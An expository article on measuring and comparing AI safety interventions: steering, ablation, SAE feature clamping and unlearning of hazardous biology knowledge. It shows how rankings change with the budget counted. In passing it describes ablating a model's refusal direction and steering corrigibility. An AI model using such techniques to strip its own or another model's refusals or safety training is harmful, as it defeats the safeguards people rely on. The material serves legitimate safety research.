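# How comparisons of safety interventions depend on how the edit budget is counted

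## What the interventions change, and what a budget limits

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can try to make one safer by training it differently or by filtering its inputs and outputs. They can also change the numbers that the finished network computes with. Here, an intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal state or stored parameters to alter one behaviour or remove some knowledge. Researchers have used interventions to make models less likely to flatter their users and to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

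Ranking these methods requires holding some quantity equal across them. That quantity is the budget, and the rule for counting it is the accounting. A researcher who reports that method A beats method B "at equal budget" may mean that both altered the same number of components, moved the model's internal state by the same distance, or lowered its score on a general knowledge test by the same number of points. A rank reversal occurs when A beats B under one accounting but loses to it under another.

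*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) contains a small example of how the counting rule matters. It compares two schemes that intervene on only some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model generates. Both have a setting p, the nominal probability of intervening, but at the same p one scheme touches fewer tokens because it acts only within a bounded window. When the two are compared at the same share of tokens actually changed, neither wins throughout. One keeps its lead at reducing toxic text over much of the range, while the other is competitive at making the model express fear.

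### Activations and weights

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. They call the running sum the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each token separately. So, for each token,

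stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at layer 5 can still matter at layer 20.

The numbers in the stream and the other numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that do the computing. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that a developer can therefore easily switch off a change to activations, whereas fine-tuning, or further training of the weights, is hard to undo.

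### Four families of intervention

**Ablation** means setting something to zero. It may be a whole component of the network, or a direction in the residual stream. To ablate a direction r (a vector of length one), researchers subtract from each activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, apply ablation at every layer and every token position. Ablation has no strength setting, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, and always removes the whole component along r. This can produce an activation that the rest of the network cannot use, and one model in that paper began to output nonsense.

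Useful directions do not come labelled, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one tool for finding them. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction d and an activation strength f, so that

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and most of the f are zero for any given token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. One can ablate a feature by setting its f to zero, or clamp it, which means forcing f to a chosen value, often a negative one. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found ablation ineffective for removing biology knowledge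 and turned to negative clamps, which can be weak or strong.

**Steering** adds a vector to the stream while the model runs. The commonest recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They take a multiple-choice question and append first the answer letter that shows a behaviour, then the letter that shows its opposite. They record the activations at that letter in both cases and subtract one from the other. The average difference over many questions is the steering vector v. At one chosen layer, and at every token after the user's prompt, they then compute

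x′ = x + c v,

where c is the coefficient. A positive c strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. With Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the average probability of answers showing corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at c = 1 and 0.45 at c = −1. Larger coefficients degraded the text, so the researchers limited the range. Each choice of layer, coefficient and so on is one operating point of the method.

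**Unlearning** aims to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest unchanged. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), most methods for language models do this by fine-tuning after the main training on a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains text on which the model should not change. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical method called CUT. One term in its training objective pushes activations on the forget set towards those of a model prompted to act as a novice in the subject. A second term, weighted by a constant α, penalises changes in activations on the retain set. The training updates the weights of only three layers.

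**Weight editing** also changes stored numbers, but it uses a formula instead of further training. It can overlap with the other families. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the direction r from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream produces a model that behaves identically to one with ablated activations. This is one edit if the budget counts directions, but it changes a large share of the network's weights.

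Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the relationship in a general form. If a layer computes Wh + b from its input h, then most interventions replace it with

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Fine-tuning can change both W and b. Steering changes only b. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, the first allows about 16.8 million altered parameters and the second 4,096, yet both act by adding some vector to the activations. The difference is that a steering vector is the same for every input, while the vector that ΔW produces varies with h. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between the two kinds of change, which may break down when the changes are large. Its steering method trained 0.04% of the parameters and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. A raw count of parameters would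 rate these as wildly unequal interventions.

### Spending, gain and damage

Reports on interventions often fail to distinguish three quantities: the edit itself, which counts against the budget, the intended effect, and the side effects. An intervention described as "light" may make a small edit or have few side effects, and the reader cannot always tell which is meant.

An intervention can lose most of its effect while the weight edit that a budget limits barely changes. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering interventions into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect of ablating refusal but reversed only 0.4% of the edit.

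Gain and damage need separate measurements too. Li and colleagues measure gain as the fall in accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58.5% to 57.0%. SCRUB, an older unlearning method, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions only to 45.2% and did more damage, reducing MMLU to 53.7%. CUT did better on both measures, so no accounting is needed to rank it above SCRUB. But CUT's MMLU average hides a large drop in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material, so whether CUT is nearly harmless depends on who will use the model.

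Damage is the hardest of the three to define, because "everything else" has no natural boundary. Farrell and colleagues compared clamped SAE features with RMU, a fine-tuning method of the same type as CUT. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated MMLU questions but seemed to do less harm to the prediction of ordinary web text. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the measure of damage, even before the choice of how to count the edit. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, score steering methods on many safety-related tests at once. Their measure of damage, which they call entanglement, squares the change on each test that the steering did not target. An accidental improvement therefore counts as much as an accidental loss of the same size, which makes the measure better suited to checking that other behavior is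 unchanged than to checking that it is unharmed.

A budget can limit either the size of an edit or the damage it causes. The gain is not limited, because the comparison is meant to measure it. Allowing each method ten features limits the size of the edit but not its side effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limits the damage instead. He allows a loss of one, three or five percentage points on general benchmarks and looks for the coefficient that produces the most behavioural change within that limit, however large or small the edit.

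Another way to cap damage uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. Suppose a model gave two words an even chance, and after an intervention gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed. KL divergence measures damage on off-target text, which the intervention was not meant to affect. On the target text it also includes the gain, since the wanted effect is itself a change in the model's predictions.

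Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that switching from one cap to another can change individual results. They built an edit to shift a Llama model between "is" and "are", and computed it in two ways from the same SAE features. They then rescaled the second version to match the first in either length or KL divergence. The first version put the intended word ahead in 175 of 304 cases. When matched by length, the second version failed in 11 of those cases and succeeded in one other. When matched by KL, it agreed with the first in every case. Some of this agreement comes from the design, because the researchers set the strength using the same outputs they later scored. KL matching also does not always give the closest match. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately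 at each token left an average gap of 0.012 in the model's raw scores, compared with 0.047 for KL.

### One direction at one layer, or at 26

Even if everyone agrees to cap the edit, its size can be measured in more than one way. For example, two methods might use the same steering vector of length 40 in a model with 26 layers, like the 2B version of Gemma 2. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Method A adds the vector at one layer, while Method B adds it at all 26.

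Both methods use one direction, so they are equal if the budget counts directions. If it counts layer-edits, A makes one and B makes 26. Total length depends on how the lengths are combined. Summing them gives B a total of 26 × 40 = 1,040, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives √26 × 40, or about 204. Both rules give 40 for A.

The plain sum, 1,040, is how far the residual stream would be displaced after the last layer if the layers did not react to the change, because all 26 pushes point the same way and the stream carries each of them forward. The root of summed squares treats the 26 pushes as one long vector with 26 parts and takes its ordinary length. In a real model the layers do react, and may amplify or cancel a push, so neither figure predicts the final displacement.

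The way the budget is counted matters a lot when a researcher tries to make the comparison fair. Suppose B may use no more than A's total of 40. Under the plain sum, B gets a push of about 1.5 at each layer. Under the root of summed squares, it gets about 7.8. If the cap applies to each layer separately, B keeps the full 40 at each layer, and a cap on the number of directions doesn't limit length at all. B might well lose under the plain sum and win under the per-layer cap.

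Published comparisons contain the same ambiguity. In the study by Siu and colleagues, every method works with a single direction at a time. CAA adds its direction at one layer. Their ablation method removes its direction from the input of every layer and from the output of every attention and MLP block, which makes 78 places in a 26-layer model. This set-up is reasonable for comparing the methods roughly as their inventors use them, which was the study's aim. But a better score for ablation could come from the operation or from the number of places where it is applied.

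The figure of 40 also means different things in different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports typical lengths of the residual stream, at the layers it uses, of about 10 in a LLaMA model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. A push of 40 is therefore four times the length of the stream in the first, equal to it in the second and a thousandth of it in the third. Dividing the length of the push by the length of the original activation gives the relative norm, which removes this difference. However, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that a model's outputs are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two pushes of equal length can still differ in their effect.

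Which of these quantities should count as the budget depends on the claim being made. The count of directions suits a claim about how few concepts one has to locate in the model, the count of layer-edits suits a claim about how much of the network one has to edit, and the norms suit a claim about how strong the edits have to be. The table lists the ways of counting in use and the quantity each one caps.

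| Accounting | Caps | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features or directions | Spending | How many dictionary entries or directions the method alters | The strength of each change, and the number of layers and tokens it reaches |
| Quota per layer | Spending | How many edits each layer receives | The strength of each edit, and how much each layer matters to the behaviour |
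| Share of tokens | Spending | How often the method acts | What it does each time |
| Number of weights | Spending | How many stored parameters may change | How far each one moves, and in what pattern |
| Norm of the change | Spending | The length of the push, absolute or relative | Its direction, the model's sensitivity to it, and the rule for adding up layers |
| Output shift (KL divergence) | Damage, on off-target text | How far predictions move on a chosen set of texts | The size of the edit, and the effect on all other texts |
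| Lost capability | Damage | The permitted drop on chosen benchmarks | The size of the edit, and any ability that the benchmarks do not test |
| Compute | Spending, in processing rather than edit size | The work of building, tuning or running the method | The size of the edit and all its effects |

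## Counting the features that are changed

The most literal budget for an SAE-based intervention is the number of features it changes, which most papers write as K. K is easy to state and check, but it doesn't measure how strongly a method changes each feature or how much of the model's knowledge one feature covers, and both vary widely.

### Choosing and clamping the top K

When Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a model, they used a forget set of text related to biological weapons and a retain set, WikiText, made up of Wikipedia articles. They ran the model on both sets and recorded the share of tokens on which each feature fired (had an activation above zero). They discarded features that fired too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1% of tokens, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget set and targeted the top K. Whenever a target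 feature fired, they replaced its activation f with a fixed negative value −c, and otherwise they left it unchanged.

Each replacement adds −(f + c)d to the residual stream, where d is the feature's direction. If d has length one, this change has length f + c. Ablation sets c = 0, so the change has length f.

The ranking rule determines which features are edited, so two teams with the same K can edit quite different features. Farrell and colleagues also tried a rule based on attribution. For each test question, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, clamped the top 20 to see whether the answer changed, and dropped features that made too many unrelated answers wrong. On one of their two models, this rule was slightly better at finding features with few side effects. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*,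 use the average squared activation instead. They keep features whose ratio of this average on the forget set to that on the retain set is in the top 5 or 10%, then take the K with the highest average on the forget set. With the same kind of clamp and equivalent strengths, their features left accuracy on hazardous biology questions 8% lower on average than Farrell's did, with similar accuracy on MMLU.

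### The same K at different strengths

Suppose ten features each have an activation of 5 and point in perpendicular directions. Ablating all ten moves the residual stream by √10 × 5, or about 16. Clamping just one of them to −20 moves it by 25, so the edit with K = 1 is larger.

Farrell and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this matters. They took one feature from the ninth of 18 layers in Gemma 2B, an early open model from Google. The feature fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They asked the model why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and it chose the right option, A, with a probability above 0.99.

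Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and values down to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15, the model's confidence in A began to fall. By about −18 to −20, it chose a wrong option, C, with a probability above 0.99. More negative values achieved nothing more on this question, but the added loss on web text (the increase in the model's error when it predicts the next token) grew by several orders of magnitude, though it stayed small in absolute terms. So with K = 1 throughout, the intervention was useless, effective or needlessly damaging, depending on c. Even the effective setting didn't always work. When the researchers tried all 24 orderings of the four options, the model still answered correctly in five.

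For a broader test they moved to Gemma 2 2B and clamped sets of 10, 20 and 50 features at several strengths, all in one SAE at layer 3. They scored only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings, so that lucky guesses would not count as knowledge. Clamping 10 features added less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50, while the number of features made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy. These results make K, the number of features changed, awkward to use as a budget. A bigger budget normally can only help, since a method need not use all of it. But a comparison that required every method to change exactly 50 features would have made this one look worse than it is.

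K cannot be used to compare clamping with RMU, because RMU selects no features. Farrell and colleagues therefore plotted unlearning against damage for both methods, with RMU at three steering strengths, three weights on the retain set and three layers. RMU did better on MMLU, while clamping seemed to do better on web text. One plausible reason is that clamping acts only where a biology feature fires, so the average over 50,000 tokens of web text includes many that it never touched, whereas RMU's altered weights process every token. The MMLU test is narrower, with about 300 questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, and clamping must have disturbed some of those subjects too. RMU's low scores on hazardous questions may partly reflect a damaged ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than forgetting. After RMU, the older Gemma model answered "A" to 62% of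 questions, compared with 25% before.

The target features in this method both detect biology and supply the direction of the push. Farrell and colleagues separated these roles by keeping the detector but pushing along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. In Gemma 2 2B, this substantially reduced unlearning and increased the added loss. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. In that model, at least, the K chosen features seem to have served mainly to detect biology, and a large push in almost any direction was enough to produce the unlearning.

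### When the clamp applies

Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE methods would need to improve to match fine-tuning. Two papers from 2025 report that improvement, which came mostly from changing what triggers the clamp.

Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), a method from Muhamed and colleagues, computes the share of each input's tokens on which at least one target feature fires. The researchers usually set a threshold at the 95th percentile of that share on the retain set, so about 5% of retained texts exceed it. If an input exceeds the threshold, DSG clamps every target feature at every token, including features that were not firing. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers prove that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate would catch more forget texts, assuming that a text with a higher share is always at least as likely to come from the forget set.

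The researchers compared DSG with RMU and with Farrell's original method, which they call static clamping. For each method, they used the settings that worked best while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on a few hundred MMLU questions. The original model scores 100% on the hazardous questions because they kept only those it reliably got right. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Best setting, biology | Accuracy, biology | Best setting, cybersecurity | Accuracy, cybersecurity |
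|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static clamping | 5 features at −200 | 59.2% | 10 features at −500 | 52.7% |
| RMU | No features selected | 50.0% | No features selected | 88.0% |
| DSG | 20 features at −500 | 29.6% | 30 features at −500 | 26.7% |

DSG performs best on both subjects by a wide margin. Static clamping performs worse than RMU on biology but much better on cybersecurity, so the 2024 conclusion depended partly on the subject. Muhamed and colleagues think RMU did worse on cybersecurity because its forget set there was smaller.

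The budget in this comparison is lost capability, and K can vary. If K had been the budget, DSG's best biology setting would have used four times as much of it as static clamping's. The edits differ even more in strength. If we treat the feature directions as perpendicular and ignore the original activations, 20 features at −500 push each token by about 2,240, while five at −200 push it by at most about 450. DSG makes a much bigger edit to the texts it flags and none to the others. Muhamed and colleagues also compared the two kinds of clamp with equal numbers of features, 20 and 30. Static clamps stronger than −100 removed the knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, while the dynamic version kept it above 99%. At equal K, most of the advantage came from deciding when to intervene, which a count of features does not measure.

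*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem of what to count. If any of ten selected biology features exceeds a small threshold, its "Refusal Clamp" sets one other feature, which an automatic labelling system associated with refusal, to −500. The ten features only trigger the edit, so a budget of K = 5 would allow the method if K counts the features changed, but not if K counts the features selected.

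A second variant, "Clamp Prime", clamps the selected features themselves, only when they exceed a threshold slightly above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues compared both variants with RMU on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 58.6% to 31.5% with RMU, 29.9% with Clamp Prime (five features) and 27.2% with Refusal Clamp. Accuracy on the harmless MMLU subjects was 57.1% for the original model, 58.3% with RMU, 55.2% with Clamp Prime and 53.5% with Refusal Clamp.

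The researchers choose a winner by multiplying the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that a model keeps by the share of above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions that it loses. Refusal Clamp scores highest at 0.823, followed by RMU at 0.807 and Clamp Prime at 0.796. But Refusal Clamp keeps only 94% of the original MMLU accuracy and Clamp Prime keeps 97%, so the 99% rule that Muhamed and colleagues used would disqualify both and make RMU the winner without any change to the models. Refusal Clamp's lead over RMU is also small given a known bias in the comparison. The researchers trained RMU to preserve Wikipedia text but chose their SAE features by contrasting dangerous biology with safe biology, which they acknowledge probably inflates their method's score on subjects that touch on biology.

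It is also unclear why Refusal Clamp works. If the refusal feature is labelled correctly, setting it to a strongly negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. The method may instead be disrupting the model whenever biology comes up. Both the edited model and the RMU model produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked them by adding an optimised string of text to a biology question.

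### One concept, several features

Even if the strength and the trigger were fixed, K would still have its second weakness, which is that the breadth of a feature depends on the dictionary it comes from. A small dictionary might have a single feature for biology. Through feature splitting, a much larger one can have separate features for viruses, bacteria and genetics, and may have no general biology feature. Ablating the biology feature in the first dictionary uses one unit of budget, while ablating the same topics in the second would use three or more.

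*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, also measures a related fault called absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to fire on some instances of it. An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at a time. Every pig is a mammal, so firing both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature is redundant, and the SAE may learn "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. In the paper's example, a feature for words starting with S might work on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. An intervention on that feature would miss the same 5%.

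Two dictionaries of the same size also differ in the units they contain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred when they trained the same SAE again from a different random start. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues draw the general conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical unit is one that any good dictionary has to contain and that does not break down into smaller ones. If features are not canonical, then changing ten features from one dictionary is not the same amount of editing as changing ten from another.

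The effect of splitting on a comparison at fixed K is hard to predict. Narrower features might make an intervention worse, because K of them no longer cover the whole concept, or better, because each one carries less unrelated material, and there is evidence for both effects.

Karvonen and colleagues found the first effect in one of their tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR). The test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. The researchers ablate the K features most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy the classifier recovers on balanced data. At a fixed K, most kinds of SAE did worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The decline persisted for most designs when the researchers varied K from 5 to 500, so they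 suspect splitting or absorption, rather than just the fact that a fixed K is a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and so keep some broad features, generally improved with size.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, found the second effect, but only in their larger models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model knows about only from fine-tuning. They trained SAEs on the layers of four models, with dictionaries of 4K (4,096) to 64K features. To make a model forget an author, they took each feature's average activation on that author, subtracted its average on the retained authors, and weakened the 50, 100, 200 or 500 features with the largest difference.

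The main measure, selectivity, is the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise in loss on the retain set. A value of 1 means the intervention raised both losses by the same amount. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
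| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Forgetting is about twice as selective in GPT-2 Small as in GPT-2 Large with the smallest dictionary, but with the largest it is more selective in GPT-2 Large, by an even wider margin. A researcher who fixed K and tried only one dictionary size could conclude that either model forgets more selectively, depending on the size chosen. The gain in GPT-2 Medium is less certain, since the 95% interval for its last value is 3.48 ± 0.86.

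The results on SCR and TOFU conflict less than they seem to, because the two scores measure different things. SCR measures completeness, since the classifier recovers only if the K features hold most of its information about gender. Selectivity, the score used on TOFU, is a ratio, so a method that forgets very little can still score well if it harms the retained authors even less. Splitting should lower the SCR score and may raise selectivity.

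Hatua and colleagues report the raw changes in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is the exponential of the loss. As the dictionary grew from 4K to 64K, the increase in perplexity on forgotten authors shrank from 94.3 to 18.3 in GPT-2 Small but grew from 8.2 to 132.7 in Llama. The same procedure, over the same range of K, therefore became about five times weaker in GPT-2 Small and 16 times stronger in Llama. In Llama the increase on retained authors also grew, from 3.0 to 23.8. If the budget allowed an increase of at most 5 on retained authors, only the 4K and 8K dictionaries would qualify at these settings, although the 64K dictionary has the best selectivity. A gentler intervention with the 64K dictionary might also qualify and might still win, but we can't tell from the table.

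K also overstates how much these interventions change. Hatua and colleagues multiply each selected feature by a weight that depends on its rank score. The top feature keeps about 2% of its activation, a feature halfway down the range of scores keeps about 14%, and the last selected feature keeps all of it. At K = 500, many of the selected features may hardly change.

To explain the gains, they measured how far forget and retain texts use the same features, by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on either. They first counted only the 2,048 features that best distinguish the two. But 2,048 features are 50% of the smallest dictionary and only about 3% of the largest, so they repeated the measurement with every feature in use. With a 64K dictionary, the overlap among the 2,048 features is 0.47 in GPT-2 Large and 0.74 in Llama, so GPT-2 Large appears to separate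 the two kinds of text better. Among all features in use, the overlap is 0.80 in GPT-2 Large and 0.33 in Llama, so Llama separates them much better. Interventions that change 500 features have a similar problem, since 500 features are 12% of a 4K dictionary and 0.8% of a 64K one.

Differences in training could also explain part of the contrast between the GPT-2 family and Llama. As the dictionary grew, the researchers reduced for GPT-2 the penalty that keeps features sparse, but held it constant for Llama, so dictionary size was not the only thing that changed in the GPT-2 runs.

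### Rankings that move with K

If K is arbitrary, the choice of K should at least not affect which SAE comes out best. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, varying K from 5 to 500 on SCR and on a related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP ablates the K features most important to one classifier and checks that this classifier performs worse while others do not. The relative performance of the designs stayed consistent from K = 5 to K = 50, but not at K = 500.

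That is fairly reassuring for anyone who works with a few dozen features, but Chanin's later audit is less reassuring. He examined six of SAEBench's measures in three ways. First, he ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs had to be noise. Second, he trained four clearly different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, along with four close variants from three random starts each, and scored them all repeatedly during training. Third, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each SAE recovered them. He did not audit SAEBench's unlearning test, so his noise figures do not apply directly to the biology results above.

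The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that noise would produce less than 5% of the time. It equals 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five repeated runs. The table gives it for the measures that depend on K. The two kinds of probing use the K features to classify texts and do not change them.

| Measure | K | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
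|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| Sparse probing (5 datasets) | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing (5 datasets) | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes (113 datasets) | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes (113 datasets) | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

At K = 50, one SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as another on TPP for a single run of each to be enough to tell them apart. At K = 10, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.039, which is higher than the average score of 0.025. The probing measures are much steadier, especially the version with 113 datasets. Among the measures without a K, the threshold is 0.016 for a test of how well a language model can describe the features. For RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing the others, the threshold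 ranges from 0.004 to 0.075 depending on the part of the test.

Chanin's repeated runs also show a lead that depends on K. He tested two SAEs from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. At K = 10 the smaller dictionary scores clearly higher on SCR, 0.287 to 0.174, but by K = 100 it no longer leads, with 0.347 to the larger dictionary's 0.364. This is consistent with splitting, if the larger dictionary needs more features to cover the same concept. On TPP, however, the smaller dictionary scores higher at every K.

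A second problem is that scores can fall during training, when an SAE should be improving. For all four of the clearly different SAEs, TPP scores rose at K = 10 or below and fell at K = 50 or above. SCR scores also fell for all four at K = 50 and above, and for two of them even at K = 10, the usual setting. Taken at face value, the results at large K mean that training makes an SAE worse. Neither test ranked the SAEs consistently between low and high K.

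The artificial data suggest that the tests are at fault. Across the 35 SAEs, the rank correlation between the SCR score and the true quality of the dictionary was +0.65 at K = 10, −0.15 at K = 100 and −0.64 at K = 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower when K was large. Even at K = 10, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores had no correlation with true quality at K = 10 and a correlation of +0.60 at K = 500. No single K makes both tests trustworthy, and Chanin recommends using neither.

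Noise can also determine which SAE scores best when the SAEs are similar. For nine of 34 scores, including SCR at K = 10 and TPP at K = 10, each of the three random starts produced a different winner among the four close variants. Chanin cautions that this is no more than chance would produce, since picking winners at random would give three different ones about 38% of the time. His breakdown of the variation in scores is better evidence. The choice of variant explained 9% of the variation for SCR at K = 10 and 10% for TPP at K = 10, and the rest came from the random start and from fluctuation during training. The variant's share was above 20%, the level he treats as reliable, for only seven of the 34 scores, none of them SCR or TPP scores.

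The two studies are compatible if the stability that Karvonen and colleagues found comes from comparing very different designs. Chanin's data support this. The various measures ranked his SAEs in broadly similar order when the SAEs differed greatly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for close variants. A large gap can persist as K changes between 5 and 50, but a single K or a single run is not enough to establish a small one. Even a result that is stable over that range may be invalid, since a test can be consistently wrong.

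### The case for a small K

The best argument for counting features is that people can read a short list, which has little to do with measurement. Karvonen and colleagues used K = 20 for their main results because someone can inspect 20 features by hand, and they regard 500 as beyond any reasonable limit for human analysis. SCR automates a procedure in which a person looks through the features that a classifier uses and removes the irrelevant ones, which is feasible only if the list is short.

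Inspecting features can also be useful in practice. Muhamed and colleagues tried DSG without any forget or retain data, choosing 20 features for each subject by searching a public database of written feature descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity". This beat RMU and static clamping with a suitable threshold, though they had to try several thresholds to find good ones. Fine-tuning offers no comparable way to choose an edit by reading what it will affect. If a target feature also fires on ordinary text about survival and adaptation, as the one in the bat example does, a reviewer knows to check for side effects there.

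A small K supports a stronger claim with ablation than with clamping. If setting 20 features to zero removes a concept, those features must have held nearly all of the information the model was using for it. A strong negative clamp does not require this because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, steering a few key features can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. In Farrell's experiment, ablating the feature left the answer about bats intact and clamping it at −20 reversed the answer, so the model evidently had the knowledge elsewhere and the clamp overrode it. Ten clamped features may be convenient controls for a reviewer to understand, but their number is a poor guide to how much of the model's knowledge they contain.

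## Dividing the budget among layers

A budget of K edits can be divided among layers in two ways. One is to pool the edits, ranking the candidate features from all layers together and editing the K with the highest scores. The other is to set a quota for each layer. Methods can rank in opposite orders under the two rules, even when the total number of edits allowed is the same.

Suppose a model has three layers and the budget is six edits. A feature's score is how much ablating it reduces an unwanted behaviour. Method A has six features in one layer that score 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and its features in the other two layers all score 1. Method B has two features in each layer, all scoring 5.

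| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of six edits | 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 39 | 6 × 5 = 30 | A |
| Quota of two per layer | 9 + 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 21 | 6 × 5 = 30 | B |

A quota can't raise a method's total in this kind of sum, because the same features could also be chosen from the pool. How much it lowers the total depends on how concentrated the useful features are, so A's total falls by 18 and B's stays the same. A compromise is to allow the six edits in any layer but cap the number per layer. With a cap of three, A scores 27, still less than B. With a cap of four, it scores 32 and beats B.

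The pool is the better test of a claim that a method can suppress a behaviour with six edits. The quota makes A use four edits on features that barely matter, so the result is weak evidence of what A can do. A quota makes more sense if the claim is about how good a method's features are at every depth.

The sums assume that the effects of separate edits add and that a score of 5 means the same thing in every layer, but either assumption could be wrong.

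### Pools and quotas in safety research

Safety researchers use both rules. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ranks individual MLP neurons across all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, and its top 20 safety neurons are all in the last eight layers. A quota of one neuron per layer would allow 36 edits but could include at most eight of those 20. Ablating the top 50 changed the wording of the model's refusals without making it produce harmful content, so a high score does not guarantee a large effect on safety.

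*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer thresholds. In each layer, it selects a fixed fraction of neurons that matter most on malicious prompts, excludes any that also matter on harmless prompts, and ablates the rest of the selection. It tests fractions from 0.1% to 40%.

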